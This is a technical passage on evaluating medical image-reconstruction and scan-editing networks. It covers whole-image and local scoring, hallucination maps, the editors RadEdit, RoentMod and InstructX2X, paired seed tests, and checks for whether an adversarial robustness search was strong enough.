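In a search of this kind, the tester adds a small artificial feature to the full image, simulates the faster scan, and looks for the feature that the network reproduces worst. The output should show this feature, so the reference image must also contain it, whereas the reference stays the same with an ordinary perturbation.

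The tester also has to find out where the feature was lost. The faster scan may have skipped the measurements that would have recorded it, in which case no network could recover it from the data. To check, the tester can compare the remaining measurements with and without the feature. If they differ by clearly more than the noise but the output doesn't show the feature, the network lost it. Similarly, for a translation tool, the tester can add a lesion to the source scan and compare the latents with and without it. If they are practically identical, the encoder dropped the lesion.

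An artificial feature may be easier or harder to lose than a real one, so Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested real lesions in a follow-up, *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*. A radiologist marked cartilage and meniscus lesions in fastMRI knee scans, and a classification network assessed whether the reconstructions preserved them. The rate of lost features was 4.8%, and training the reconstruction network to withstand the search reduced it. This rate is closer to a clinical failure rate than an average SSIM is, but it depends on how good the classification network was.

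Calivá and colleagues also cite a study that found knee scans accelerated up to fourfold to be interchangeable with ordinary scans, although readers sometimes disagreed about small but clinically relevant features. So a tool can pass a comparison of overall diagnostic quality and still lose details that treatment depends on.

### What each scoring method misses

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
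|---|---|---|
| PSNR or SSIM of the whole image | A reference image | A small lesion that appears or disappears |
| Overlap of outlines (Dice) | An outlining program or manual outlines | Changes that leave the outlined edge where it was |
| Lesion detector | A program trained on that type of lesion | Other findings, and lesions the program overlooks |
| Hallucination map | A reference image and a mathematical model of the scanner | Errors below the chosen threshold |
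| Scanning Fourier ring correlation | An aligned reference image | A uniform error in brightness, or a hallucination spread thinly over several patches |
| Radiologist without a reference | Reading time | A lesion erased without a trace, or convincing false anatomy |
| Radiologist with a reference | Reading time and a reference image | Whether a reader would have noticed the error unaided |

Whole-image scores are weak because a lesion can occupy a very small share of the image. A lesion of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 0.1% of a chest X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This is a realistic size. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a set of annotated chest X-rays in which the median calcification covered about 0.07% of the image and the median nodule about 0.19%.

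Suppose the lesion is brighter than its surroundings by 10% of the brightness range, and the tool erases it. The mean squared error is about $0.001 \times 0.1^2 = 0.00001$, so

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{0.00001} = 50 \text{ dB}.$$

An error of less than one grey level out of 256 in every pixel would give the same score, and nobody would see it.

Real outputs also contain ordinary errors, which hide the loss further. If the tool's image has a PSNR of 34 dB with the lesion, it still has about 33.9 dB without it. SSIM hides the loss for the same reason that it hides a false vessel. Even a score of zero in every window that touches the lesion would lower the average by only 0.0014. But in a 64-by-64-pixel box around the lesion, the loss alone gives a PSNR of 26 dB. The tester can compute this local score for any lesion whose position is known, but an invented lesion could be anywhere.

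Whole-image scores can also disagree. For the E2E-VarNet on knee images, Buğday and colleagues' perturbations left the average output SSIM at 0.93, which suggests a mild change, but the normalised root-mean-square error was 0.42 for the outputs, compared with 0.02 for the inputs.

Comparing outlines can also miss the loss of a small lesion. If a program outlines the liver and the tool erases a tumour inside it, the outline may not change at all. Outlining the lesions themselves works better, but a combined score can still hide the loss of a small one. Suppose a patient has one lesion of 1,000 pixels and another of 25, and the tool erases only the smaller one. The Dice score is still $2 \times 1{,}000 / (1{,}025 + 1{,}000) = 0.99$. The tester should check each lesion separately.

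A lesion detector's own errors can look like failures of the tool. If the detector finds 90% of the lesions in any image and its errors on the two outputs are independent, it will find 9% of lesions in the ordinary output but miss them in the perturbed one, even if the tool preserved every lesion. The real share will probably be smaller, because a detector tends to make the same errors on two nearly identical images. Running the detector on outputs with random perturbations of the same size gives a baseline for comparison. If the search itself used the detector, the tester also needs to check the results another way, because a search can fool a classifier while the object is still in the picture, as Liu and colleagues found with everyday objects.

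### Locating the error

A hallucination map shows where in the image an error lies. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, by Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the FDA (2026), describes a version that Bhadra and colleagues developed for reconstruction. This version uses the scanner's matrix $A$ to separate out errors in the patterns $h$ with $Ah = 0$, which leave no trace in the measurements. Such errors must come from what the method assumed or learned about typical images, so the map shows what the network invented or left out among the patterns the scanner could not measure.

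This method shows the tester the cause of an error as well as its location, but it is hard to use. Kc and colleagues note that developers may not have the scanner's matrix, that splitting the matrix takes a lot of memory, and that there is no general rule for how large an error must be to count as a hallucination. The method also doesn't apply directly to software that translates an MRI into a CT-like image, because no such matrix links the output to the input.

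Kc and colleagues propose scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), which needs only the image and a reference. A Fourier transform breaks a small patch into patterns that range from coarse to fine, and each ring $q$ in the transform holds the patterns of one fineness. For a patch $f_1$ from the output and the matching patch $f_2$ from the reference, the correlation is

$$\text{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum_{\text{ring } q} \hat f_1 \hat f_2^*}{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{ring } q} |\hat f_1|^2 \, \sum_{\text{ring } q} |\hat f_2|^2}},$$

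where the hats mark the transforms and the star the complex conjugate. The value is 1 if the patterns match and near 0 if they are unrelated. It normally falls towards the fine end, where noise dominates. The method flags a patch if the correlation drops below a set level too early, while the patterns are still fairly coarse.

Kc and colleagues tested two networks, SRGAN and SR-WGAN, that sharpened CT images whose resolution the researchers had reduced fourfold. For CT, they used patches of 64 by 64 pixels and a level of 0.5. They chose the frequency cut-off from hallucinations they had marked in five slices after consulting a medical officer. It was about a third of the highest spatial frequency the pixels can represent, which corresponds to patterns that repeat every 3 mm. In a second experiment, they reconstructed children's brain MRIs from a third of the measurements, using a U-Net trained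 on adults and a total variation method. They set the MRI cut-off using Bhadra and colleagues' map.

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, ordinary interpolation | 32.9 | 0.82 | 39.0% |
| CT, SRGAN | 33.7 | 0.86 | 6.5% |
| CT, SR-WGAN | 36.1 | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| MRI, all measurements | 30.5 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| MRI, one third, U-Net | 28.2 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| MRI, one third, total variation | 28.1 | 0.93 | 21.4% |
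| MRI, one third, inverse Fourier transform | 27.7 | 0.92 | 30.6% |

The U-Net's SSIM was only about 0.03 below that of the image from all the measurements, but its share of flagged patches was 22 times as high. Kc and colleagues and a medical officer examined the flagged MRI patches and found real anomalies in the great majority, such as a lost sulcus and thickened grey matter. In one CT image, SRGAN made fat look like air, which could mislead a radiologist looking for a perforated bowel.

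The percentages are not rates of clinical failure, however, because a flag means only that fairly coarse detail disagrees with the reference, whether through blurring, aliasing or invented anatomy. Ordinary interpolation mainly blurs an image, yet it had the most flagged patches among the CT methods. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that SR-WGAN's higher rate could reflect false alarms. They also show hallucinations that the method missed in one slice and caught in neighbouring ones. The CT results come from a single patient, who also supplied the five slices used to set the cut-off, and the MRI results come from four images. The paper reports no count of the errors in unflagged patches, so the miss rate is unknown.

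The correlation also misses uniform scaling errors, which matter for radiotherapy. If the output is the reference multiplied by 0.9, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, and the correlation remains 1. A synthetic CT that is uniformly too dark would therefore pass. The tester should check average brightness in each tissue separately.

With these additions, the method looks useful for latent-space tests that have a matched real scan. Without one, a tester could use it to find where the ordinary and perturbed outputs differ, but it would not show which output is right. Kc and colleagues did not test this use.

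### Classifiers that read embeddings or latents

Testers can automate the scoring with a large pretrained network. Many such networks summarise an image in a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a small classifier predicts a finding. If the prediction changes after the perturbation, the tester records a failure. This method may miss changes to a small lesion, which may hardly affect the embedding.

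Muthyala and colleagues tested this with five pretrained networks, some trained on medical images and some on ordinary photographs. They altered a small patch in chest X-rays and trained a classifier to tell from the embedding whether an image had been altered. One alteration imitated the fine, net-like texture of early lung scarring and covered 32 by 32 pixels of a 1,024 by 1,024 image, the same 0.1% as in the example above. A simple classifier given only the pixels at that location detected the texture perfectly (AUROC 1.00). For that texture and a fainter haze over a larger area, classifiers that used the whole-image embedding scored between 0.50 and 0.59, little better than guessing. The same networks could recognise an enlarged heart with an AUROC of up to 0.91, so good results on large findings are weak evidence of good results on small ones.

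The information is lost when the network combines its local features into one summary. RAD-DINO, one of the five, can process an image as a grid of 37 by 37 squares. The altered patch touches four to nine of these 1,369 squares, so even if the change is clear, those squares make up less than 1% of an average over the grid. When Muthyala and colleagues used only the features from the altered squares, the classifiers were almost always right. On real calcifications, nodules and masses, local features reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 for every network and type of lesion. The comparison regions were random patches from other patients' images, and some may have been outside the lungs, which would make the task easier. Still, a tester who knows where a lesion should be has good reason to score the local features instead of the summary.

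Size is probably not the only problem. In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) examined whether embeddings place images with the same finding close together. For each image with a finding, they compared its similarity to the five nearest images with that finding and to the five nearest without it, drawn from equally large sets. They called the image discordant if those without the finding were closer. An embedding with no information about the finding would make 50% of images discordant. For ten trained networks and 12 findings on chest X-rays, the rates ranged from 28% to 43%.

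Classifiers missed the finding in 30.1% of discordant images and in 16.5% of the others. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no association between discordance and the size of the finding, and they stress that their measure does not predict which images a classifier will miss. Combining classifiers by majority vote barely reduced the misses. Among 263 images that were discordant for most networks, a single classifier missed the finding in 42.6% on average, and a majority vote missed it in 41.8%. Counting a finding as present whenever any of the 11 classifiers reported it cut the misses to 4.9%, but it also produced false positives in 88% of the images without the finding.

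Reading the image generator's latent directly would be faster, since the program would not have to decode each image. *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2026) compared classifiers trained on original images, on latents, and on images decoded from those latents. It covered five autoencoders and four kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Classifiers did about as well on decoded images as on the originals, so the latents must have held most of the information needed to classify the images. Yet classifiers trained on the latents did worse. Their balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across diagnoses) was at least 18 percentage points lower on skin lesions with every autoencoder, and 6 to 13 points lower on chest X-rays.

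Dombrowski and colleagues call this the learnability gap. They suspect that autoencoders spread diagnostic information over fine patterns that the decoder can use but an ordinary classifier cannot easily learn. Fine-tuning an autoencoder on medical images made its reconstructions more accurate but did not close the gap. Part of the gap could come from their use of different networks for latents and images, although more tuning and extra training help from an image classifier narrowed it only partly. The results also concern whole-image diagnoses, so they don't show that every small lesion survives encoding.

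If a classifier's prediction from the latent is unchanged, that is weak evidence that the image is unchanged. It is safer to decode the latent and score the image. A classifier on the latent can still be a fast first filter, since it processed 64 times as many images per second in Dombrowski and colleagues' comparison on ordinary photographs.

### From a cheap screen to an expert reading

A tester may have thousands of perturbed outputs and only a few hours of a radiologist's time. A reasonable order is to run the cheap checks on everything and use them to decide what the experts read first:

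1. Compute PSNR, SSIM and the average brightness of each tissue for the ordinary and perturbed outputs. Do the same with random perturbations of equal size. This finds images with gross damage, but a good score does not clear an image.
2. Compare the images patch by patch, against a real reference if one exists. Score every known lesion in its own box.
3. Run a lesion detector on the decoded images and count each lesion separately. Use a detector that played no part in the search.
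4. Give the suspicious images to radiologists, mixed with ordinary outputs, without the reference and without saying which are which. Ask for a normal report and whether the image is fit for use.
5. Show the radiologists the reference and ask whether the perturbed output is wrong and whether the error would change the patient's care.

Radiologists have to read the output without a reference first, because once they have seen the real scan they can no longer judge the output as they would in a clinic. In one of Kc and colleagues' CT examples, a single loop of bowel became two, which was visible only by comparison with the reference. If the radiologists accept such an image at step 4 and find a harmful error at step 5, and the tool's own checks gave no warning, the tester has found a silent failure. If they reject the image at step 4, it is still a failure, but not a silent one. Where no reference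 exists, as for the altered part of an edited scan, radiologists can establish at step 5 only that the finding changed or that the anatomy is impossible.

The experts should also read a random sample of the images that passed every automatic check. Suppose the checks flag 100 of 2,000 outputs, and radiologists read 100 of the remaining 1,900 and find no failures. At 95% confidence, up to about 3% of those 1,900 images, or about 56, could be failures that the checks missed.

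## Testing tools that edit scans from instructions

A tool that edits scans from instructions must make the requested change without altering the patient's other anatomy or disease. Most of the evidence concerns latent diffusion models that edit chest X-rays. It comes from ordinary use, in which researchers varied the instruction, mask or edit strength but did not search for harmful changes to the latent.

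### Two ways to fail

The chest X-ray described earlier shows fluid around a lung and a small nodule that should stay. An editing tool told to remove the fluid might leave some of it, or might erase the nodule along with it. Either result can look like a normal X-ray.

In *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trace both failures to attention, the calculation that brings information from the text and the rest of the image into each part of the image. Through attention, an edit to one region can distort anatomy elsewhere, while a small, faint lesion may not appear because it produces only a weak response. The researchers added a separate control for each problem to a version of Stable Diffusion. Without the anatomy control, SSIM fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Without the disease control, an automatic score for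 the requested finding fell from 0.71 to 0.66, but SSIM stayed at 0.80, so a tester who measured only SSIM would have missed the loss.

An edit can also make the requested change and look realistic but still show a different patient. Posada, Karbole and colleagues studied this in *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026), using cross-sectional scans of the retina (OCT) from people with macular degeneration. They compared three ways of editing with the same latent diffusion model. SDEdit adds noise to the original scan, then removes it under a new text description. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses attention maps from the original description, and InstructPix2Pix learns from pairs of real scans of the same eye.

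Four clinically trained readers each judged whether the two images in each of 240 pairs showed the same eye. A quarter of the pairs were real scans, included as a control. When the researchers chose SDEdit's settings for realism and editing success alone, readers judged that its edits showed a different eye more often than the same one. With the other two methods, they did about as well as on real pairs. A lower edit strength preserved identity better, with little loss of realism or editing success. This test can miss the loss of a small lesion, because a reader can still recognise the eye without it.

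Testers should therefore check every requirement on the same image. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) counts an edit as valid only if

$$V = U \times T \times (1 - C) \times R = 1,$$

where $U$ is 1 if the output is usable, $T$ is 1 if the requested change is there, $C$ is 1 if something else changed and $R$ is 1 if the structure and image quality are acceptable. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image applied these criteria to 240 requests. Separate averages can hide how often an editor gets everything right. If 90% of edits make the change and 90% leave the rest alone, the share that do both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

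### How three editors confine the change

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, use two masks. The edit mask covers the region to change, and the keep mask covers anything that must stay. They introduced the keep mask because of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so the two appear together in training images, and an editor that removes the pneumothorax tends to remove the drain too. RadEdit works in three steps:

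1. Encode the scan and compute a series of noise values that leads from a noisy latent back to the original one.
2. Denoise step by step. Inside the edit mask, the noise estimate is $\epsilon_0 + 15(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the network's estimate with the text and $\epsilon_0$ its estimate without. This pushes the image strongly towards the text. Elsewhere, RadEdit uses $\epsilon_0$ alone.
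3. After each step, put the original latent values back inside the keep mask.

Areas outside both masks can adjust slightly, so the edit has no visible border.

Because these steps run on the latent, the keep mask protects latent values rather than pixels. If the encoder has already dropped a nodule, the mask preserves the healthy tissue that replaced it. The decoder also draws on neighbouring positions, so pixels near the edge of a protected region may still change.

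Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, use no mask. They combined the text encoder and denoiser of RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, with Stable Diffusion's image-to-image program. Like SDEdit, RoentMod adds noise to the scan's latent and denoises it under a description such as "right upper lobe mass". A strength setting from 0 to 1 controls how much noise it adds. Too little leaves no room for the new finding, and too much replaces the patient's anatomy. A radiologist compared 100 combinations of strength and text guidance on five scans, and the team settled on a strength of 0.4 and a guidance of 4. (The paper prints the two values the other way round, but the ranges it tested fit only this reading.)

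Min, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, describe InstructX2X, which computes its own mask. The program estimates the noise in the latent twice, once with the instruction and once without, and the size of the difference at each position gives a relevance map $R$. It then multiplies $R$ by a mask $M$ of the places where the finding usually occurs:

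$$G = M \odot R.$$

InstructX2X changes the image only where $G$ is at least 0.1 and shows $G$ to the user as a coloured overlay. The masks come from boxes that radiologists drew on other patients' X-rays for eight findings, so they don't show where this patient's disease is. For any other finding, $M$ covers the whole image and only $R$ limits the edit. The overlay shows where the program could make changes, but not whether the changes are correct.

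### Testing a general-purpose encoder

RoentMod uses the autoencoder from the general-purpose Stable Diffusion unchanged. A tester should first encode and decode some X-rays without denoising and check whether small findings are still visible. If a nodule is missing from the decoded image, lowering the edit strength won't restore it.

The encoder's weights are public, so a tester can also run an encoder attack without the developers' help and then submit the altered scan to the full editor. Earlier evaluations of RoentGen can't replace this test, because RoentGen starts from noise and text and never encodes a patient's scan. RadEdit needs its own test because it uses the autoencoder of a later model, SDXL, also without retraining.

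### What the evaluations measured

RoentMod has the most direct evidence from radiologists. Cooke and colleagues took 100 chest X-rays with no recorded disease and used RoentMod to add each of eight findings to every one, producing 800 edited images. Two readers each assessed 400 of these without knowing which finding RoentMod had been asked to add. (The paper describes both readers as board-certified in one place, but one of them as a resident in another.) They judged 93% of the images realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images for six of the findings, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules.

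The readers also found many changes that nobody had requested, in images that mostly looked real. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes edema. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings, and half of the images with added nodules showed edema. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the study included no unedited X-rays for comparison, so it is unclear how often the readers would have called a real scan unrealistic or reported an enlarged heart in it.

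The RoentMod paper compared edited scans and real follow-up scans with the original to measure how well RoentMod preserved a patient's anatomy. The edited scans were closer to the original according to one image-comparison network, but the follow-up scans were closer according to two others. These results only weakly support the paper's claim that RoentMod preserves anatomy about as well as a real follow-up scan.

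Pérez-García and colleagues evaluated RadEdit mainly with other models, and Cooke and colleagues list it among editors without radiologist review. In one test, Pérez-García and colleagues added edema to healthy lungs, and a separate network then outlined the lungs. The Dice overlap between its outlines and the originals was 95.5% on unedited X-rays, 93.9% after RadEdit, and about 80% after LANCE, which edits without masks. RadEdit evidently preserves the lung border much better than LANCE, although the test did not measure changes to ribs or nodules.

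Min and colleagues used classifiers to measure how well the edited images matched the target diagnoses, and other networks to test whether the patient's recorded race and age could still be predicted. Higher scores are better.

| Editor | Disease | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real follow-up images | 84.7 | 99.6 | 88.8 |
| InstructX2X | 83.3 | 97.7 | 82.8 |
| InstructX2X without the region limit | 83.5 | 96.2 | 82.0 |
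| RadEdit | 82.8 | 80.3 | 48.2 |

Removing the region limit made little difference to these scores, so most of InstructX2X's advantage probably comes from its training on pairs of X-rays from the same patient. The comparison may also be unfair to RadEdit. It was designed for masks of the patient's own disease and report-style descriptions, but it received InstructX2X's generic masks and edit instructions. The paper's conclusion mentions assessments by radiologists but gives no results from them. A race or age classifier could easily produce the same output after an edit removes a nodule.

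### General-purpose editors on medical images

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) created MedEBench to compare image-editing tools, most of which had no medical training. It contains 1,182 pairs of real before-and-after images from the web, covering 70 tasks in 13 parts of the body. Some are scans, but many are photographs of skin, noses or teeth. Each pair comes with an instruction, an outline of the region that should change and a description of the expected result.

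MedEBench measures preservation as the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and edited images outside the outlined region. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, scores editing accuracy and visual quality.

| Model | Accuracy | Preservation | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| ICEdit | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| InstructDiffusion | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
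| InstructPix2Pix | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Imagic | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Paint-by-Inpaint | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| SEED-X | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

InstructPix2Pix ranked first for preservation partly because it often changed too little. An editor that returned every image unchanged would score a perfect 1 on that measure. No model had an accuracy above 0.38 on the spine. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

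Two experts ranked the models' outputs for 260 samples. Their rankings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.79 for accuracy and 0.82 for both preservation and quality. The scores therefore seem suitable for ranking editing models, but not for detecting the loss of a small lesion.

Liu, He and colleagues also checked whether InstructPix2Pix's attention fell on the right region. For the key word in each instruction, they averaged the attention maps over all denoising steps, kept the strongest part and compared it with the outlined region. They scored each match by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect match scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.19 for feet to 0.59 for the torso.

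They used this overlap to diagnose failed edits that left the rest of the image intact. A high overlap suggests that the model located the region but did not make the change, and a low one suggests that its attention was elsewhere. The score also depends on the size of the region. An attention map that covered the whole image would score 0.5 if the correct region filled half the image, but only 0.05 if it filled a twentieth. A high overlap also does not rule out damage outside the region.

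In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review images from Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator and editor. Nano Banana edited real fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, by adding shadows or a background pattern. One expert saw each original beside its edited version and rated how plausible the edited one was. The ratings averaged 4.21 out of 5 over 95 images, with 3.90 for shadows and 4.56 for patterns. The expert did not separately rate whether the edits preserved the patient's own lesions.

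Nano Banana generated the carotid ultrasound images from text with no source patient, so they were not edits. An expert saw 50 pairs of images whose prompts specified different body mass indexes (BMI) and tried to pick the image with the higher BMI in each pair. The expert was right in 18 pairs, wrong in 16 and unable to decide in 16. Yet the images averaged 4.00 out of 5 for plausibility, which shows that an expert can find images plausible without being able to see the attribute the prompt requested. However, BMI may be hard to judge from any carotid ultrasound, and Peng and colleagues report no comparison with real pairs.

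### A paired test

To test an editor's response to a latent perturbation, a tester can choose a scan with one finding to change and another that must stay, such as the fluid and the nodule in the earlier example. The basic experiment needs four runs:

| Run | Latent | Instruction | Random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Remove the fluid | 1 |
| B | Perturbed | Remove the fluid | 1 |
| C | Original | Change nothing | 1 |
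| D | Original | Remove the fluid | 2 |

Runs A and B need the same seed because a change of seed would hide the effect of the perturbation. An editor such as RoentMod turns the latent $z$ into a noisy one,

$$z_t = \sqrt{a}\,z + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the random noise and $a$ sets how much of the original remains. With the same seed, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the noisy latent by exactly $\sqrt{a}\,\delta$. If $\delta$ has length 8 and $a = 0.5$, this change has length 5.7. In a latent of 16,384 numbers, a new seed alone typically causes a change of length 128, more than 20 times as much.

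The wording of the "change nothing" instruction depends on the editor. InstructX2X takes commands, but RadEdit and RoentMod take a description of the finished image, so for those two the tester should describe the findings already visible in the original scan. A generic phrase for a healthy scan could remove the disease. Pérez-García and colleagues used "No acute cardiopulmonary process" to do that. If the editor uses masks, the tester should use the same ones in all four runs.

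| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| A removes the fluid and keeps the nodule, and so does B | This perturbation caused neither failure in this scan |
| The nodule is missing in A | The editor failed without any perturbation |
| The nodule is missing only in B | The perturbation probably caused the loss, at least with seed 1 |
| The nodule is missing in B and D but not in A | The loss may depend on the random noise, so more seeds are necessary |
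| The nodule is missing in C | The editor loses it even without a request for change; decoding the latent directly shows whether the autoencoder is responsible |
| The fluid is gone in A but remains in B | The perturbation probably blocked the requested edit |

A single new seed is a weak control. Suppose the tester runs both latents with 20 seeds not used in the search for the perturbation. If the nodule is missing from 1 output with the original latent and from 15 with the perturbed one, the perturbation is clearly harmful. If the counts are 6 and 7, the perturbation has little effect, but the editor has a serious fault in ordinary use.

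RadEdit's keep mask won't necessarily prevent a failure in run B. The mask restores values from the latent that RadEdit received, so if the perturbation removed the nodule from that latent, the mask keeps it missing. Run B also doesn't show that a real scan could cause the failure, so the tester still has to check whether the perturbed latent is reachable from a real scan.

To score the outputs, the tester needs an outline of the permitted region that doesn't come from the editor. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* points out that a score computed only outside the editor's own mask shows no error by construction.

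### When an editor's error counts against a diagnostic model

Developers also use editors to stress-test diagnostic models. Pérez-García and colleagues removed signs of disease from X-rays but kept features that a classifier might wrongly rely on. They tested one classifier that they suspected of relying on such features and another trained in a way that made this less likely. The table shows both classifiers' accuracy on real and edited images.

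| Edit | Suspect classifier, real to edited | More robust classifier, real to edited |
|---|---|---|
| Remove COVID-19, keep the hospital's image markings | 99.1% to 5.5% | 74.4% to 76.0% |
| Remove pneumothorax, keep the chest drain | 93.3% to 17.9% | 93.7% to 81.7% |

The test assumes that the editor has removed all of the disease. If the editor left part of the pneumothorax in 10% of the images, a perfect classifier would report it, and the test would count these correct answers as errors and give the classifier an accuracy of 90%. If the editor removed the drain as well as the pneumothorax, a classifier that relies on drains would give the right answer and pass, so the test would miss its fault.

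The more robust classifier is a useful check on RadEdit. The suspect classifier labeled about 82% of the edited pneumothorax images as diseased, while the robust one labeled about 82% as disease-free. They therefore gave different results on at least 64% of the images, so incomplete editing is unlikely to explain most of the suspect classifier's errors. It could explain some of the robust classifier's remaining errors, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to a mild reliance on drains. A radiologist could settle this by examining the images that both classifiers labeled as diseased.

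Automatic filtering helps only partly. Pérez-García and colleagues used a network trained on X-rays and reports to discard edits where the change in the image did not match the change in the text. They warn that this network may be biased and that its score is poorly suited to detecting the artefacts they saw with other editors.

RoentMod's unrequested changes create a similar problem. If a classifier reports an enlarged heart after RoentMod adds a lung mass, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut, or the heart in the edited image may really be enlarged. Cooke and colleagues therefore compared the classifiers' predictions with how often their readers had seen each unrequested finding. They also caution that an edit may contain changes that no reader can see but that still affect a classifier.

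Running the editor with a "change nothing" instruction can reveal such traces. Peng and colleagues added a small, harmless calcified spot to normal chest X-rays and left the pneumonia X-rays unedited. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.957, which they interpret as normal images shifting towards pneumonia. But only the normal images had passed through the editor, so any trace it left would also have affected only that group. The tester should pass both groups through the editor with the "change nothing" instruction and measure the AUROC again before attributing the drop to the spot.

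Comparison with real images provides a stronger check. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a variational autoencoder that changes the apparent scanner or the patient's recorded sex. It encodes an image, changes that attribute and decodes the same latent. They measured how much each classifier's performance changed on these edited images and on real images from the other scanner or sex, with similar proportions of each diagnosis. They also tried simple changes such as blur and contrast.

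For scanner changes in chest X-rays, results on edited and real images had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple change. For recorded sex, the correlation was 0.85, compared with about 0.47. In mammography, it was 0.69, and the edited images gave the right direction of change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size. For one mammography scanner, the edited images had an average error of 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 of the best simple change. The correlations pool results from related classifiers and the same test images, so they are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent comparisons.

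This supports using such edits to compare classifiers under the kinds of change that Stammel and colleagues tested, but individual images can still be missing a lesion even when the match is good on average. Checking the match also requires real images from the new setting, which developers often lack. They could validate an editor on a scanner for which they have real images, then use it more cautiously for others.

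If no suitable real images exist, a method that doesn't use an image generator could serve as a cross-check. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes a deterministic way to find an image that is close to the original but that the classifier assigns to another class. The result may not look like a real scan, but it can't contain a generator's hallucinations. If the same weakness appears with both methods, the editor is less likely to be the cause.

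## Judging a claim that a model is robust

If a search finds no harmful perturbation, either the tool is robust or the search was weak, and the published result looks the same in both cases. A reviewer therefore has to check how strong the search was before accepting a claim of robustness. This is especially important if the developer has added a defence, because some defences mainly make failures harder to find.

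### How a weak search makes a tool look safe

A search can stop too early. If no pixel may change by more than 0.05 and each step changes it by at most 0.001, ten steps can cover only a fifth of the allowed change. Very large steps can jump over the worst point. The right step size also varies between models. Ramanaik and colleagues, who developed GRILL, used a setting of 0.0001 for four of their autoencoders and 0.01 for the fifth. They also plotted the damage against the number of steps, and it rose quickly and then leveled off. Without a curve like that, a reviewer can't tell whether a search had finished.

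A search from too few starting points can also miss a failure. If one starting point in ten leads to a failure, a search from one point misses it 90% of the time, and a search from ten still misses it 35% of the time. The report should count the worst result for each patient. If one starting point in ten removes the lesion in every patient, averaging over the starting points gives a failure rate of 10%, even though every patient is affected.

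Blocked gradients, as in the earlier flattened decoder example, are harder to notice. Some defences block the gradient, on purpose or by accident. Rounding can also block it, since its slope is zero almost everywhere. Ramanaik and colleagues point to earlier work in which classifiers with coarsely rounded weights looked robust only because the gradient could not get back through the network. If a rounding step is the cause, the tester can keep it when running the tool but skip it when calculating the gradient.

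A test can also overstate robustness by leaving the defence out of the search. Suppose a developer adds a program that removes faint patterns from every scan before encoding. A search on the encoder alone will mostly find patterns that this program removes, so the defence will look excellent. An adaptive attack includes the program in the search and looks for patterns that survive it. Detectors are open to the same kind of attack. Buğday and colleagues chose not to train a network to recognise their perturbed MRI measurements, because they expected attackers to add the detector's output to the search objective and defeat it.

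### Checks a reviewer can run

| Check | Sign that the original search was weak |
|---|---|
| More steps and starting points | The damage keeps growing |
| Other objectives and distance measures | One of them finds worse damage within the same budget |
| A search without gradients | It does more damage than the gradient search |
| Perturbations found on a similar model | They do more damage than those found on the tool itself |
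| A larger budget | The damage falls, or the tool survives a budget at which a failure must exist |
| Random noise of the same size | It does as much damage as the search |

A gradient-free search only runs the tool and compares the outputs. In a simple version, the tester makes a small random change, keeps it if the damage grows, and repeats. This is slow. Measuring the slope along every number in a latent of 16,384 numbers takes 16,385 runs, whereas backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward and one backward pass. A working gradient search should therefore do much better than a gradient-free one. If it does worse, the gradient is probably blocked or misleading.

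For the transfer check, the tester runs the search on a similar model without the defence and feeds the result to the defended tool. A search run directly on the defended tool uses more information about that tool, so it should do at least as well as the transferred result.

The budget check relies on logic alone. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the worst damage can't fall as the budget grows. And if the budget is large enough to turn one patient's scan into that of another patient without the lesion, a perturbation that removes the lesion certainly exists. A search that doesn't find it is faulty. (The tool is not at fault in this case, since it should draw no lesion when the scan shows none.)

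A search that passes all these checks could still have missed a failure. But each check takes little work compared with building a defence, so a robustness paper that includes none of them deserves little trust.

### Noise in training

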